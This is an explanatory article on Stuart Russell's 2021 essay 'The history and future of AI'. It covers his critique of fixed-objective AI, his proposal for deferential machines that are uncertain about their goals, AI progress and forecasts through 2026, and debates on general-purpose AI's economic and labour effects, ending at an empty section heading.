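# Stuart Russell's 2021 essay "The history and future of AI"

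## Where the essay came from and what it argues

"The history and future of AI" is a twelve-page essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published in the autumn 2021 issue of the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*. In it, Russell tells economists what artificial intelligence can do, what may come next, and why the usual way of building AI systems will stop working as they move into the real world.

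Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook on AI. Russell also works on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, and co-founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI).

### From a keynote to a journal issue

The essay began as a talk. The Bank of England, the Centre for Economic Policy Research (a network of economists) and the Brevan Howard Centre at Imperial College Business School had planned a conference for 25 and 26 March 2020. Its purpose, according to the Bank of England's *The impact of machine learning and AI on the UK economy* (2020), was to stimulate academic research on how machine learning and AI would affect the Bank's policy objectives. The programme listed a one-hour keynote by Russell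 on the first morning, with the same title as the later essay. Because of Covid-19, the organisers replaced the conference with a series of recorded talks.

In *The impact of machine learning and AI on the UK economy*, the remarks that opened the event, David Bholat (2020) introduced the keynote and described three meanings of "AI". Some people mean automation, including robots. More often they mean machine learning, the statistical methods that find patterns in data and make predictions from them. Others mean a machine more intelligent than people in general, which Bholat, then a senior manager at the Bank of England, called "the stuff of sci-fi". Much of Russell's argument concerns machines of roughly that kind, so his main worry was a speculative topic at the conference. The topic has since become more central. At the June 2026 conference that produced the Bank's *Transformative artificial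 intelligence (AI)*, the economist Anton Korinek gave a keynote on long-term growth under such systems.

The journal issue followed eighteen months after the recordings. Bholat and Susskind (2021) introduced it in *The assessment* as a collection on AI and financial services, based on the conference papers. Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist, had been due to chair the conference session on the labour market. RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists ten articles in the issue, each with at least one author from the conference programme. Several deal directly with finance, covering fairness in credit scoring, competition in financial markets, and machine learning in British financial services. Russell's abstract does not mention finance. The closest parallel to his abstract in that of *The assessment* is a plan to end by reflecting on "a more distant world" of far more advanced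 AI.

### The argument in outline

Oxford University Press lets non-subscribers read only the essay's abstract. Russell (2022) makes a closely parallel argument in *If We Succeed*, which anyone can read in full. It appeared the following spring in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The outline below comes from the 2021 abstract, and the definitions and examples come from the 2022 essay, which may differ from the earlier one in detail.

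*The history and future of AI* (Russell, 2021) starts from what Russell calls the standard model, in which people give an AI system a fixed, known objective and the system acts to optimize it. Such systems have been increasingly successful. Russell summarises the state of the art and its likely course over the next ten years. In the 2022 version, this forecast includes a swing away from relying on deep learning alone (deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, whose behaviour comes from data). General-purpose AI lies further ahead and would need substantial breakthroughs. Russell thinks the timing of these breakthroughs is much harder to predict than their effect, which he expects to be enormous.

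Russell, however, expects the standard model to become "increasingly untenable in real-world applications", because people cannot specify their objectives completely and correctly. They can in a board game, where the rules define winning and nothing outside the board matters. But a system that acts in a hospital or a city affects many things its designers care about, and it gives no weight to any that they forget to specify. Such an omission can do more harm as the system becomes more capable, so on Russell's account the standard model's success is part of the reason it will become untenable.

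Russell's remedy is a machine that does not know for certain what the true objective is. Such a machine has a reason to watch people, ask them and give way to them, since what they do is evidence about what it should be doing. The abstract describes the resulting behaviour as "more robust, controllable, and deferential". In the 2022 version Russell makes the idea precise with assistance games, formal models in which a machine must serve a person's preferences without knowing them at the start. (Preferences, here, are how a person ranks possible futures, uncertain ones included.)

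The essay's prediction about general-purpose AI and its criticism of fixed objectives are only loosely connected. The abstract joins them with "at the same time", not "therefore". An economist who thought general-purpose AI was a century away could still accept that a program recommending medical treatments does not know what a particular patient wants, which is one of Russell's examples from 2022. General-purpose AI would only raise the stakes of giving a machine the wrong objective.

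### What the standard model is

The 2022 version opens with the idea of an agent, meaning anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. People, robots, companies and thermostats are all agents. To build a good one, a designer needs to know what it means to act well, and Russell traces AI's answer through more than two thousand years of thought about rational behaviour.

Russell begins with Aristotle, who held that people take their ends as given and deliberate only about the easiest and best way to reach them. This account leaves out luck, which plays a part in most decisions. In the seventeenth century, the theologian and philosopher Antoine Arnauld proposed that people should account for luck by maximizing expected value. For each action, they would multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, then choose the action with the highest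 total.

Arnauld's rule still needs a measure of value, and the obvious one, money, gives odd advice. Suppose someone with no savings can have £40,000 for certain or toss a coin for £100,000. The coin toss is worth £50,000 on average, so a rule that counts only pounds recommends it, though plenty of sensible people would take the £40,000. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, an internal measure of how much an outcome is worth to the person who gets it. If nothing has a utility of 0, £100,000 a utility of 1 and £40,000 a utility of 0.7, then the certain sum scores 0.7 and the coin toss only 0.5. In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

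EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where *s* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of each one if the agent takes the action, and U(*s*) is its utility.

In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic argument for choosing this way. They began with conditions that a rational agent's preferences ought to meet. One is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. An agent that instead preferred C to A would pay a little to swap C for B, a little more to swap B for A, and a little more again to get C back, ending up where it started with less money. They then proved that any agent whose preferences meet all the conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function.

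This theorem is about consistency and does not establish where the utility function comes from or whether it is a good one, just as Aristotle did not say which ends to have. The omission does little harm for people, who have their own ends, but a machine has none until someone supplies them. When AI adopted this notion of rationality in the 1940s and 1950s, its designers therefore had to supply the ends. Russell summarizes this approach as "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest".

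The objective can take several forms. A route planner has a goal, such as reaching the airport, and a cost function, which might add one unit for each minute on the road. The program looks for the sequence of turns that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. If the function counts only minutes, a route past a school at closing time scores the same as any other route that takes as long, because the function doesn't include the risk to children.

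A program that learns to play backgammon by trial and error, the method called reinforcement learning, has a reward function instead. The designer might set it at 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The designer also chooses a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the program learns a policy, a rule for picking a move in every position, that maximizes the expected value of

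r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.99, a win a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 today. The program finds the policy for itself, often one that no person would have thought of. It has no say over the reward.

Russell still uses the term "standard model" and still criticizes the approach. In an October 2026 interview, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he again described it as one in which a person names the result, such as winning at chess or getting to the airport, and the system works out the actions. He said this had worked well in laboratories, where a robot could do little more than roll down a corridor and greet a visitor.

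### Why economists would recognise it

Readers of the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy* would have found these ideas familiar. An economist co-authored the 1944 theorem, and economists ordinarily use expected utility to model choice under risk. Russell makes the connection explicit in the 2022 version, writing that control theorists minimize cost functions, statisticians minimize expected loss, and economists maximize the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups.

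Economists and engineers use these functions differently, though, and Russell's argument depends on the difference. An economist who writes a utility function for a consumer is usually trying to describe wants the consumer already has. If the function is wrong, the model predicts badly, but the consumer's behavior doesn't change. A machine, however, acts on the reward function engineers give it, including any mistakes. Economists come closer to the engineer's position when they choose a measure of welfare and recommend policies that raise it, but a government still decides whether to adopt those policies.

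*Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a work on AI in education, takes the comparison further than Russell does. It traces the standard model to economic life in general, where people fix an objective, measure success in costs and benefits, and pursue the objective single-mindedly. If that is right, the fault is older than AI. But a company with a badly chosen objective employs people who can see that it is bad and sometimes say so, while a machine that treats its objective as certain has no comparable reason to stop.

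In his opening remarks at the conference, Bholat described research suggesting that machine learning could leave some borrowers worse off, notably those in historically disadvantaged groups. He concluded that it might be wise to include fairness alongside accuracy in a lending model's objective, but added that turning a concept like fairness into something a program can use is a major challenge. This is the difficulty Russell describes, applied to lending. Bholat's suggestion stays within the standard model because it adds the missing item to the objective. Russell would reply that the objective will always be missing something else.

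An economist could easily confuse Russell's term "general-purpose AI" with "general-purpose technology". Russell defines general-purpose AI as systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where people, alone or in groups, can perform well. A general-purpose technology, such as steam or electricity, is one that spreads across many industries and prompts further inventions in them. Nicholas Crafts (2021) concludes that AI is potentially such a technology in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, the article printed directly after Russell's.

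Economists use "general-purpose technology" to describe what happens to a technology in an economy, while Russell uses "general-purpose AI" to describe what a system can do. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, though it has no intelligence. Machine learning could have become one too by spreading through every industry, even if each program still did only one narrow job. A laboratory that built general-purpose AI and kept it to itself would have met Russell's definition without yet changing anyone's productivity.

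### Two abstracts and one citation

The 2021 and 2022 abstracts match almost sentence for sentence, but they describe the impact of general-purpose AI differently. In the version for economists, Russell wrote that it would have an enormous impact "on the global economy and on human roles therein". In the version for the more general readership of *Daedalus*, the impact is on society. The new wording probably reflects the audience more than a change of mind, since the 2022 version still contains a long passage on global income.

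A smaller and perhaps accidental difference is that in 2021 Russell wrote "I expect that" the standard model will become untenable, while in 2022 he left out "I expect".

The keywords of the 2021 essay are artificial intelligence, rationality, machine learning and future of work. "Rationality" is a good choice for economists, who share the concept with Russell. "Safety" and "control" are absent, so a reader looking for work on either could have missed the essay, which ends with a proposal about both.

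Few economists seem to have cited the essay. EconPapers, a website that draws on the RePEc index, showed one citation of it on a page last updated on 14 July 2025. It showed 38 for Crafts's article in the same issue, on a page updated on 24 April 2026. Crafts's article had nine more months to collect citations, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. Bholat and Susskind's article had four in March 2025, so Russell's was not the only one in the issue that economists seldom cited.

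The count covers only citations that the index picks up, mostly from research in economics. It misses most citations in computer science and philosophy, where Russell's readers are more likely to be, and those from people who read the 2021 essay but cited the free 2022 version. It also leaves out people who heard Russell speak. In December 2021, a few months after the special issue, he gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, four talks on living with AI in different parts of the United Kingdom. He was the first computer scientist the BBC had chosen to give them, according to CHAI's *Stuart Russell* (2021).

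## How far AI had come and what Russell expected next

By 2021, machines built to pursue fixed objectives could beat the best human players at chess and Go, translate between languages and check the designs of computer chips. In the 2022 version of the essay, Russell describes these successes in a short history of AI arranged by method.

### Five kinds of method

Search is perhaps the oldest AI technique. A search program looks for a good sequence of actions, or a good arrangement of a complicated object, among many possibilities without examining them all. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so there are some 700 million ways to play the next six moves, and a chess program has to ignore most of them. Deep Blue used search to defeat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in 1997.

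From about 1960, researchers worked out how to store logical statements as data and have programs derive what follows from them. Chip makers now routinely use this kind of reasoning to verify designs before production. Logic helps less when the facts are uncertain, and in the 1980s researchers turned to probability. A probabilistic program starts with a model of how causes produce observations, then works backwards from the observations to their likely causes.

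Russell's spring 2021 lecture slides, *The Future of AI*, give a detailed example of a system that monitors for violations of the nuclear test-ban treaty. Its model covers how often seismic events occur, how long their waves take to arrive, and how often a station misses a signal or records a false one. From the recordings of 150 stations, the system infers what happened and where. Russell said in 2022 that the first model took only a few minutes to write. It used a probabilistic programming language, in which a person writes the model and a general algorithm does the inference.

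In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. A bank can train one on past card payments to spot fraud. Deep learning extended the method to images, speech and translation. It also produced GPT-3, a very large network that predicts the next word in a text. Russell thought GPT-3 showed "intriguing abilities" to answer questions, but he warned that deep learning systems often fail on unfamiliar cases, rely on accidental patterns in their data, and need far more examples than a person does.

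Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error method behind the backgammon program described earlier. It has handled Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible states, whereas older algorithms from economics and operations research typically handled up to a million. Companies also use reinforcement learning to bid for advertising space.

Russell expected modest advances in perception and dexterity to bring robots onto roads and into warehouses, farms, mines and wars. He thought language understanding might improve as much as image recognition had in the previous decade. Search engines would then answer questions directly, and people would have capable personal assistants and tutors. This part of the forecast came true well within the decade. However, the assistants grew out of models like GPT-3, which Russell had expected the field to rely on less.

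### The predicted return to logic and probability

End-to-end deep learning trains a single network to turn raw input into final output. In a self-driving car, that network would turn camera images directly into steering. In a modular car, a network might pick out the cyclists and pedestrians, and a separate program would use explicit positions, speeds and probabilities to predict where they will go and plan a path around them. Engineers can read and correct what passes between the two parts.

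In the 2022 version, Russell thought it likely that within a decade the field would move back towards modular systems built on logic and probability. Deep learning would still be crucial for connecting them to raw perceptual data. He gave Waymo's self-driving cars as an example and admitted that his view was "far from universally shared".

He gave six reasons. The first was the weaknesses of deep learning just described, and the second was that these might contribute to the failure of flagship projects such as self-driving cars. Third, a system that people can analyse as knowing things and reasoning from them is more rigorous, more transparent and easier to build in parts. Fourth, neural networks are a clumsy way to express general knowledge. You can state in one line of logic that anyone's grandmother is the mother of one of their parents, but a fixed circuit has no simple way to represent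 "anyone". Fifth, a learner needs prior knowledge to generalize reliably from a few examples. Sixth, being able to improve a system by telling it something, without collecting more training data, is enormously useful.

Russell was already making this forecast in 2021. In his slides from that year, he asked "Deep learning ad infinitum?" above a remark by the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2017 had seen more promise in models closer to ordinary computer programs. Another slide charted the growth in papers on probabilistic programming.

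Russell thought general-purpose AI was further off. Suggestions that it needed only more data or computing power "seem overly optimistic", he wrote. Language systems already processed thousands of times more text than any person had read, yet their understanding was "brittle and often parrot-like". He thought the field needed conceptual breakthroughs in areas including language understanding, decisions over long timescales, and learning that builds on existing knowledge.

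Nobody could say when these would come. Russell quoted John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take "five to 500 years". Russell thought this was still true.

### The case for scale

Many researchers expected the opposite. The best-known statement of their view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who wrote that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". His evidence was a pattern that had repeated for decades, in chess, in Go twenty years later, in speech recognition and in computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method that makes better use of more computing power.

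A year later there was a formula to go with the history. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a number that is lower when a model predicts text better. The loss fell along a smooth curve as computing power grew, approximately

L ∝ C^(−0.05),

where L is the loss and C the computation used in training, provided that the model and its data grew in step. Ten times the computation therefore cut the loss by about 11 per cent. That is a small return, but the trend held over several orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it. The formula did not show that a model with a lower loss would be able to plan or do research. People who expected scaling to go most of the way had to assume that such abilities would come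 with better prediction.

Sutton and Russell disagree less than it first seems. Sutton objects to building in what people already know, and wants "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Russell points out that a machine can learn modular, well-defined representations from data, as science has done. A system that discovered its own logical concepts through heavy computation would satisfy both of them. Their main disagreement is over Russell's sixth reason. Russell sees an enormous benefit in giving a machine knowledge directly, while Sutton thinks this helps in the short run but holds the field back later.

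### What happened in 2025 and 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR puts GPT-3's horizon at about nine seconds. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, but this is still a great deal of progress in a short time on decision-making over long timescales, one of the things Russell said was missing.

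The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, which makes the later gains more impressive than the earlier ones.

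Work inside companies is messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's update also included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models tried to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

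AI has gone much further in mathematics, where a reader can check an answer step by step. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's release in October of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large class called NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. "Parrot-like" described GPT-3 fairly, but it doesn't fit systems that can produce such proofs. Russell's complaint about data has held up better, since language models still learn from far more text than anyone could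 read.

### Was it scale?

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than extra computation to the recent growth in capabilities. Companies first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and write code. Faisal, in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of error in predicting text, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

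Russell was right that more data and computing power would not be enough by themselves, but the missing part was more learning. He had listed both language models and reinforcement learning among existing methods, and much of the advance came from combining them on a large scale. Sutton had named learning and search as the two methods that keep improving with more computation.

Algorithms and computation are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements do little for small models but a lot for large ones. A company without much computing power would therefore gain less from the same idea. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Progress also depends on data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026)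 trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, a tiny fraction of what leading models use, so the proportions may differ for those models.

Progress in pretraining has recently sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models and found that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and a falling loss can reflect better algorithms or data as well as larger models. Whatever the cause, the faster fall is evidence that pretraining has not run out of room to improve. Some people, though, think scaling is nearly exhausted. Constantin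 (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes an expert study that concluded it is hitting limits. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues, much as Russell did in 2022, that many key innovations are still missing and that enlarging language models "won't be nearly enough" for superintelligence.

### Do proof checkers count as a return to logic?

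Lean, the program that checked the Unique Games proof, belongs to the logical tradition in Russell's history. A person or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. A neural network working with Lean is a modular system with the rigour Russell wanted. AI systems that use calculators, databases and search engines are modular in the same loose sense.

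Russell expected networks to handle perception and pass the results to logic and probability, which would do the reasoning. In the recent proofs, however, the network does the reasoning and a logical program checks it. The program is not always necessary. When an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, nine mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

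Automatic checking may matter more during training. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works well in those fields because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates a general speed-up to the first "reasoning models" of 2024 and cautions that the speed-up may be smaller where answers are hard to verify. Logic has therefore become a useful source of feedback for neural networks, which is a smaller role than Russell predicted. The knowledge itself is still stored in the network, where nobody can read it or correct it line by line.

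The prediction could still come true, since the decade runs to about 2031. It would seem much more likely if the leading systems began to store knowledge in a form that people could inspect and edit.

### When, according to whom

Most forecasts of very capable AI are now near the early end of McCarthy's range. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, debated the economist Ege Erdil in November. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo put the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 above 50 per cent, while Erdil put it at around 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation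 is 2040. These milestones all differ somewhat from Russell's general-purpose AI, but even Erdil's date is only 19 years after the essay.

Recent forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months and found that forecasters with strong records, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. This supports Russell's claim that breakthroughs are hard to predict. But it counts against giving a range of five to 500 years, because such a range doesn't indicate that the early dates deserve the most attention.

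Russell's recent warnings sound more urgent. In June 2026 he said humanity was losing control of AI, according to *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). In the October interview reported by InternetUA, he gave no date for general-purpose AI and did not discuss scaling.

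## What general-purpose AI would do to the economy and to work

Russell is vague about when general-purpose AI will arrive, but in the 2022 version of the essay he says it could be worth $13.5 quadrillion, by his calculation nearly 180 times the world's annual output.

Russell starts from the goal of sustainably giving everyone on Earth a living standard that people in a rich country would call respectable. He sets this, "somewhat arbitrarily", at the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would then have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year.

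To value that increase today, Russell discounts future income at 5 per cent a year, so that $105 next year counts the same as $100 now. At that rate, a fixed sum paid every year for ever is worth the sum divided by 0.05:

674 / 0.05 = 13,480 trillion dollars, or about $13.5 quadrillion.

This assumes that the whole increase arrives at once. If it takes ten years, Russell puts the value at $9.4 quadrillion, and if it takes twenty, at $6.8 quadrillion. He does not state what path output follows in the meantime. If it rose in a straight line over *T* years, the value in trillions would be

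674 × (1 − e^(−0.05*T*)) / (0.05² × *T*),

which gives about $10.6 quadrillion for ten years and $8.5 quadrillion for twenty. Both are well above Russell's figures, so he probably had a slower start in mind. Growth at a constant percentage rate, which adds little in the early years, comes closer, at about $9.7 and $7.1 quadrillion.

A tenfold rise in world output per person would require constant growth of 26 per cent a year over ten years, or 12 per cent a year over twenty. Russell points out that the last tenfold rise took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010. That is about 1.2 per cent a year.

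Russell chooses the final income first and then calculates what reaching it would be worth, so this is not a forecast of growth. He does not subtract the cost of the machines, and he compares the goal with a world whose output stays at $76 trillion forever. With ordinary growth of 3 per cent a year, output would reach $750 trillion in less than 80 years anyway. Doubling the discount rate to 10 per cent would halve his answer.

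Russell uses the $13,500 trillion figure to explain why companies and governments put so much money into AI. The explanation would hold even if the figure were far too high, since one per cent of it is still $135 trillion. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) also includes a tenfold larger economy, but only as one of six scenarios that came out of workshops and interviews with more than 150 experts. Russell and Susskind describe none of the six as clearly achievable or clearly desirable.

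### Where the extra output would come from

The tenfold rise since 1820 needed railways, electricity, cars, computers and many other inventions. The further tenfold rise that Russell describes would need no new inventions except general-purpose AI. People already know how to build good houses, schools and water systems, but most places lack the money to hire the architects, engineers, managers and layers of subcontractors that such projects need. A general-purpose system would have all of their skills, and robots with legs, wheels or rotors would do the physical work.

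In the getAbstract interview *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Russell calls this "Everything as a Service". Two centuries ago, travelling from Lucerne to Los Angeles would have been a dangerous project lasting years. Now a traveller taps on a phone for a minute and arrives the next day. Russell imagines a village ordering a school building in the same way.

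Russell concedes that companies, elites or countries may hoard the technology, that economic incentives may sometimes slow its spread, and that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive. The last point matters more than its brief mention suggests, because a house needs land and materials as well as a design. If the price of a building plot rises as fast as people's incomes, a general-purpose AI that designs and builds for almost nothing will not give everyone a house where they want to live.

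### What would happen to jobs

Russell devoted the third of his Reith Lectures, in December 2021, to AI in the economy. The World Socialist Movement's *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’* briefly summarizes it. Russell accepts that automation has a "wealth effect", in which lower prices leave people with more to spend and their spending creates work elsewhere. But he expects general-purpose AI to push "virtually all sectors into decreased employment". He also thinks the gains will go mostly to people who are already rich, and said he knew of no near-term solution other than redistribution.

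Russell explained his reasoning in an interview with the World Economic Forum soon after the lectures. He imagined technology making a twin of every person on Earth, each more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing, and said he thought nobody would keep their job. The wealth effect moves workers from automated jobs to jobs that machines cannot do, so it fails when no such jobs are left.

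Russell expects job losses to come in stages, well before AI is fully general. Three or four million people pick goods from shelves in warehouses where robots already fetch the shelves, and a robot that could grasp any object would replace them "at a stroke". The jobs at risk also include those of about 25 million taxi drivers. He thinks better machine vision could affect 500 million jobs, and language understanding another 500 million. These figures are rough, and he does not forecast how many people would end up unemployed.

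Russell expects people to keep an advantage in work that depends on knowing what it is like to be a person, such as therapy, tutoring and coaching. Anyone who has hit their thumb with a hammer knows how it feels when someone else does, and a machine has no such experience. Much of this work currently pays badly. In Russell's example, parents pay a babysitter $5 an hour and an orthopaedic surgeon $5,000, though they care more about their children than about a broken leg. He thinks this is because the surgeon knows how to fix the leg, while nobody knows nearly as much about how to bring up a particular child well. He therefore wants much more research into how people can improve one another's lives, and an education system that teaches it.

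The experts in the workshops disagreed about whether this was the right aim. Some welcomed the end of traditional work and usually supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Others called such a payment an admission of failure, because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to offer.

A reviewer of the lectures, in Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), called talk of mass unemployment "historically illiterate" because cars and computers changed how societies lived rather than simply taking over old jobs one by one. This is a fair criticism of anyone who counts only the existing jobs that AI could take, such as taxi driving. It is weaker against general-purpose AI, since a machine that can do anything a person can do could also take the new jobs.

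### Susskind's answer to the twins

Daniel Susskind, the economist who co-edited the special issue and worked with Russell on the workshops, shares much of Russell's view of the technology. His lecture *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* (Susskind, 2026) lists tasks that leading economists used to think machines could not readily do, including driving, medical diagnosis and identifying a bird from a glimpse. Those economists wrongly assumed that a machine would have to copy human reasoning. Susskind prefers to assume "task encroachment", in which machines gradually take over more tasks, with no fixed boundary.

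However, he does not think this would eliminate all jobs. Susskind's *What will remain for people to do* considers machines that are more productive than people at every economically useful task, and relies on comparative advantage, the principle economists use to explain trade between rich and poor countries. Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The machine gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense for the machine to write and the person to cook.

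The same example shows why this may be little comfort. The machine takes six minutes to cook a meal that takes a person an hour, so nobody will pay a person more for that hour than six minutes of machine time costs. If a machine costs $5 an hour, a cook can earn at most 50 cents an hour. Russell's twins would take every job only if there were enough of them to do all the work anyone would pay for. With fewer twins, people would still have work, but perhaps at wages too low to live on.

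In some of Susskind's models, wages fall to zero as people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that workers can fare better, but only if the economy keeps creating new tasks in which people have the advantage. Anton Korinek and various co-authors have studied the conditions under which wages rise or collapse. Susskind calls this literature inconclusive.

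Susskind also thinks people will sometimes want a human to do a task even when a machine does it better. Chess is more popular than ever, although computers have beaten the best players since 1997. A dying person may want someone who can feel their suffering, which is close to Russell's point about the hammer. Others may believe that only a human judge should sentence people. But tastes can change, and few patients would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better the machine became. Susskind argues that a moral objection is more durable if it does not depend on results.

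### Why economists expect a slower change

Technologies can take a long time to transform an economy. Crafts found that steam, electricity and information technology each had a big effect on productivity, but only after a lag, which was substantial for steam and electricity. If the whole gain in Russell's calculation arrived 40 years late, its value today, at a 5 per cent discount rate, would fall from $13.5 quadrillion to about $1.9 quadrillion.

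Crafts also found that the first Industrial Revolution is not a precedent for a general-purpose technology badly harming workers' living standards. Its main achievement was a new method of invention, which did little for productivity growth in the short run but sped up technological progress in the long run. Crafts thinks AI may do the same by making research more productive. AI's effects could then eventually be very large, but this argument doesn't support the idea that they would phase in over ten or twenty years.

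AI's benefits may arrive before economic statistics show them. Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio (2021) tested this idea in *Artificial intelligence and productivity*, published in the same issue as Russell's essay. They treat AI as a combination of hardware, software and databases. National accounts record hardware well and databases unevenly, and do not count spending on staff training or reorganization as investment. If a bank's staff build a customer database that will last for years, statisticians may count their wages but not the database, so the bank looks less productive than it is. Later, when the database helps the bank earn more, the bank looks more productive than it is, because statisticians count the extra output but not the asset that helped produce it. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

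The dip could be large. If unrecorded investment were 5 per cent of output and grew by 20 per cent a year while recorded output grew by 2 per cent, it would take 0.05 × (20 − 2) = 0.9 percentage points off measured productivity growth, enough to wipe out most of it in many rich countries. This was a reasonable explanation for disappointing figures, but when Corrado and colleagues looked for the pattern, they found plenty of unrecorded investment and "little sign of a 'J-curve' effect". Their data come from before ChatGPT, and they say that the measurement of AI is still at an early stage.

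The most serious objection to Russell's tenfold rise is that machines cannot speed up some tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) start from the economist William Baumol's observation that when one industry becomes much more productive, its products become cheap and its share of the economy shrinks, as happened to farming. Spending shifts towards whatever remains slow and expensive. They argue that growth may then depend less on what an economy does well than on essential work that is hard to speed up.

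This limit can be strict. Suppose AI makes nine-tenths of all work free and instantaneous, but every product still needs the same amount of the remaining tenth. Even if every worker moved into that tenth, output could rise only tenfold. If AI took over half of all work, output could only double. To reach Russell's goal, machines would therefore have to take over about 90 per cent of work, unless people can easily substitute cheap machine-made things for what still requires human work. Russell cites this paper in the 2022 version, but for a different point, about weak incentives to spread AI.

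### Would full generality remove the bottlenecks?

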